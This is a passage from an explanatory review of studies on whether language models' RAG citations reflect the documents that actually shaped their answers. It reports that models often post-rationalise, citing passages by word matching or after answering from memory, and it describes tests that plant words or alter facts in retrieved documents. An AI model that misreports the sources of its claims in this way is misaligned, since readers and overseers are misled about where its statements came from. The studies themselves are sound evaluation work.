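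The second test used ELI5, a set of questions that call for explanations several sentences long, with five retrieved documents per question. Zephyr and LLaMA 2 wrote answers with their own citations. Qi and colleagues then removed those citations and had MIRAGE supply new ones, so both methods cited sources for the same sentences. There were no human labels, so they used TRUE to score the citations. Recall measures whether the cited documents together support the sentence, and precision measures whether each cited document is needed to support it.

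| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr, MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2, self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2, MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Much of MIRAGE's lead comes from recall, where a sentence without a citation scores zero. If Zephyr leaves more than half of its sentences uncited, its recall cannot get far above 45%, however good its other citations are. A newer model that reliably follows the citation format could close much of this gap. With LLaMA 2, MIRAGE had higher recall but lower precision, and the overall improvement was small.

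These figures use MIRAGE's top-5% rule for selecting cues. With the top three cues instead, its F1 for LLaMA 2 was 25.1, slightly below self-citation's. The top-three rule also had lower precision, which is surprising because 5% of the tokens in five documents should be many more than three, and should therefore bring in more irrelevant documents. The 5% may refer to the range of scores instead of the number of tokens, which is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

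Both experiments measure plausibility. The XOR-AttriQA experiment compares MIRAGE with people's judgements of support, and the ELI5 experiment compares it with a model that imitates such judgements. The argument that MIRAGE is faithful relies on its design, which uses the probabilities and gradients of the model that wrote the answer, and on a few examples.

### The burglar-alarm example

One ELI5 question was how a small paper bar code sets off a library's security alarm when nobody has checked the book out. Zephyr's answer included the sentence "False alarms can be prevented by entering the code on the keypad" and cited document 3 for it. That document is about accidentally setting off your own security system, and explains that you can "stop the siren by entering your code into your keypad".

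TRUE classified document 3 as supporting the sentence, while MIRAGE assigned the sentence no citation. Qi and colleagues consider MIRAGE correct, because a code that stops an alarm after it has gone off does not prevent a false alarm. They attribute TRUE's error to the many words the sentence and the document share.

They are right about support, but this doesn't establish that MIRAGE is right about influence. Zephyr may well have used document 3 and garbled its content, in which case a method that measures influence should cite it. The missing citation shows only that none of the sentence's tokens passed the detection threshold. That threshold is relative, so a token can depend on the context and still fall below it. A better test would be to delete document 3 and measure how far the sentence's probability falls.

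When Qi and colleagues reran the question with a different random seed, Zephyr wrote that the person can cancel the alarm by entering a password at the keypad. This time MIRAGE cited document 3. The two results are consistent with the model having used the document in the second answer but not in the first. But MIRAGE cannot check whether a statement agrees with its source, so its agreement with the facts here could be a coincidence.

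Another example shows more clearly that a document can influence a sentence without supporting it. Asked why airlines oversell flights, Zephyr began a sentence with "According to a report from Science ABC" and then gave figures from document 1. MIRAGE cited documents 1 and 4 because the name "Science ABC" appears in both titles. Document 4 plausibly made Zephyr more likely to produce the name, but it contains none of the figures, so a reader who checked it would find nothing there to confirm the sentence.

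### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, published that December, call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is among those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

The second condition is citation correctness, which makes the definition stricter than faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg use the word. If Zephyr drew on document 3 to generate a sentence that the document doesn't support, a citation to document 3 would accurately identify where the sentence came from but would not be faithful in this sense.

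In one example, a model correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany. Document 1 states this, and document 2 mentions only Berlin's nightlife. If the model took its answer from document 1, citing that document is faithful. If the model answered from parametric knowledge and then cited document 1 because it contained the same answer, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. If the model cited document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalised and wrong.

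#### Planting statements in other documents

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant material to the context should not change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model first answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset using five retrieved documents. The researchers then took short cited statements from its answers, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", appended each one to a different document, and asked the question again.

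| Document that received the statement | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". This is a share of staged cases, not of the citations that Command R+ normally writes. The rates also seem to cover only the cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened in 63–70% of them. For random documents, the paper gives the count as 116 of 936, and 936 is 70% of the 1,344 cases in that set. The set for relevant but uncited documents had 702 cases, so the 57% is probably a share of roughly 440 to 490 cases.

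The result is good evidence that Command R+ often chooses citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that it answered from memory. The document that originally supported the statement was usually still in the context, so the model could have read the answer there and attached the wrong number. The planted words may also have influenced the new answer, since repeating a phrase in the context tends to make the model more likely to produce it. In that case, the citation would be partly right about where the words came from. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the insertion leaves the model's internal process unchanged, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

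### The same test with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a comparison that the original lacked. They measured how often the model cites the altered document when the planted words are missing, and subtracted this from the rate when the words are present.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of this answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

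When words were planted in a retrieved but uncited passage, the model moved its citation to that passage for 14.0% of statements on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia and the last on other web pages. Without the planted words, the rate was zero, because the input was then the original one, for which the model had not cited that passage for that statement.

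These rates have a different denominator from the 57%, because Khan and Bhuyan counted every statement, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the new answer. The same words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even with nothing planted, so counting only the answers that contained them would raise a rate of 14% to perhaps 24% at most, still well below 57%. The remaining difference could come from the model, the prompt or the choice of words.

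The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, Qwen cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited. The 79–90% rate with the planted words therefore doesn't show that the words attracted citations. If we count only citations for the matching sentence, Qwen cited the altered passage in 11–20% of cases with the planted words and almost never without them.

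Khan and Bhuyan describe their main result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. It would be more cautious to say that four planted words can move about one citation in seven. In the Ledger example, the citation was correct before the context was tampered with. They also mention the more charitable reading that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the altered passage, since it now contains the planted words.

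They ran the same test on Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and R-Search was worse by 3.0 percentage points on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but could have missed a small one. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for themselves.

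### Changing the fact in the documents

Changing the fact in the documents is a more direct way to find out whether an answer came from memory. In November 2026, Abbas, Zia and Windridge did this in *Cited but Unused*. They found answers containing a number, usually a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. As with the football club's headquarters, the false number in the new answer must come from the passages, and the original number from memory.

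In one case, the researchers changed the date of *Smokey and the Bandit* in the passages from 1977 to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three passages for it. In another, they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated that date with citations. The second answer is false, but its citations correctly identify where the model got the date.

The main results come from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that need long answers.

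| Model | Answers from memory | Of those, share with a citation | Answers from context with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they answered from the context, so the presence of a citation gave readers almost no evidence of where the number came from.

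An earlier version of the test gave much higher rates (18.7% instead of 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B) because the researchers had changed the passages but not their titles. A model could read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would count its answer as coming from memory. Any experiment that replaces facts in documents has to check for such leaks.

#### What the rates measure

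Abbas and colleagues accept that the rates depend on how far they move the date. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false year was two to five years off, 8.2% at the usual 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model that sensibly rejects an impossible date may still have relied on the passage when the date was correct. To the extent that this happens, the test overestimates the use of memory.

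The test can also underestimate post-rationalisation, because a model that gives a date from memory when the passages agree with it may follow the passages when they don't. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the statements, and it followed the altered passages for 191 of these. Nobody knows how many of the 191 it had originally answered from memory. The published rates are therefore best read as how often a model answers from memory when the documents contradict it, which is only a rough guide to how often it post-rationalises when the two agree.

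In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model repeated the false number but also gave the true one and wrote that the source seemed wrong. In the table, these cases count as answers from context. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

#### Can a support check find these answers?

Abbas and colleagues used an entailment model to try to identify which answers came from a language model's memory rather than from the context. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from memory gets a lower support score than a randomly chosen answer from the context. The entailment model scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on all six language models, where guessing would give 0.5, and three other entailment models did little better.

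They explain this as a structural weakness, since a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with its answer. This is true in ordinary use, where a supporting passage supports the answer whichever source the model used. But it doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages no longer agreed with the answers from memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the stated number for none of the 35 answers from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers from the context. Searching the passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment models failed because they missed a changed date, which is a worrying problem separate from the structural weakness.

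Comparing the probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages worked better, averaging an AUROC of 0.79. MIRAGE's detection step makes the same kind of comparison, though Abbas and colleagues did not test MIRAGE itself. Leave-one-out averaged 0.61, and ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, was at chance (0.51).

Even the better signal was too inaccurate to use for warnings. Answers from memory were so rare that at least 55% of flagged answers were false alarms, however few answers the researchers flagged. For numbers that Qwen2.5-7B could already produce without the passages, the AUROC fell to 0.65. The signal mostly detects whether the model knows a fact, so, like other attribution methods, it has trouble when the passages repeat what the model already knows.

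In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) studied legal reasoning, where models cite named authorities instead of retrieved documents. They tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 67–100% of answers. But on one task, replacing the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed the chosen legal holding in at most 21.7% of cases. The rest of the text stayed the same, so a good lawyer might often have reached the same holding too.

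### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that stated the answer and once with an unrelated document of the same form. They then copied internal states from one run into the other, a technique known as activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence.

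Copying the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that this state indicates that the same name occurred in the document. Later layers gather this and other signals before the model selects a citation. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among those with the largest effect, which suggests that the citation can come from a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

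This would explain why a few planted words can attract a citation. But in this experiment, the relevant document always named the country in the question and the unrelated one did not, so matching names worked. Testing the model on a document about Uganda that omits its capital would show whether the model checks more than the name.

The researchers also adjusted the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening a related set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. These changes control how readily the model cites but do not make it use the document.

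### Training a model to cite what influenced it

SelfCite tries to improve self-citation by rewarding citations that pass a removal test. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, start with a statement $r$ and the sentences $E$ that the model cites for it. They add log-probability versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with the sign of the second reversed so that higher is better. If $C$ is the context, this gives

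$$\big[\log P(r \mid C) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)\big] + \big[\log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C)\big] = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

The probability with the full context cancels out of the reward. If a statement has a probability of 0.85 with only the cited sentences and 0.30 without them, the reward is $\ln(0.85/0.30) \approx 1.04$.

The reward has the same weaknesses as removal. Citing only one of the two redundant passages about Berlin gives a reward of zero, while citing both gives $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$. If the model can answer without the documents, even a perfect citation gives a reward close to zero.

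Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates ten possible citations for each statement, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. In preference training, about 2,000 examples train the model to favor the better-cited version of an answer over its original version. Both methods started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to cite individual sentences.

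| LongCite-8B with | Average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite |
|---|---|
| No change | 73.8 |
| Best-of-N sampling | 77.5 |
| Preference training | 77.9 |
| Both | 79.1 |

The preferred versions tended to cite more text, so a model could learn to cite more instead of citing better. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby citations to the original versions when these were shorter. F1 on the HotpotQA part of the benchmark was 64.1 before training. Training raised it to 71.5 with this correction but lowered it to 60.5 without it. Training barely affected the accuracy of the answers.

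GPT-4o calculated these F1 scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The results therefore show that rewarding influence improves support, but not that the trained model reports its own sources more faithfully, although Chuang and colleagues present SelfCite as teaching it to do so. A first check would be to compare the reward on new documents before and after training. Repeating the test with altered facts would be a more independent check, since it does not use the quantity that training optimised.

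### Support in newer research agents

The evidence on more recent commercial models mostly concerns citation correctness. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in May 2026 as research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, then used a language model to judge whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it.

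| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

Wallat and colleagues hold that a citation can be faithful only if the cited document supports the statement. If they are right, at most about half of GPT-5.4's citations in this test could have been faithful. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the scoring counted uncertain cases as failures and required a citation at the end of a passage to support all the uncited sentences before it.

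More searching made models' citations less likely to support their claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links remained relevant. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

Outsiders could run the test with altered facts on a commercial model to check whether such agents used the pages they cite. They would supply edited copies of the documents and would need only the text of the answers, not access to the model's parameters.
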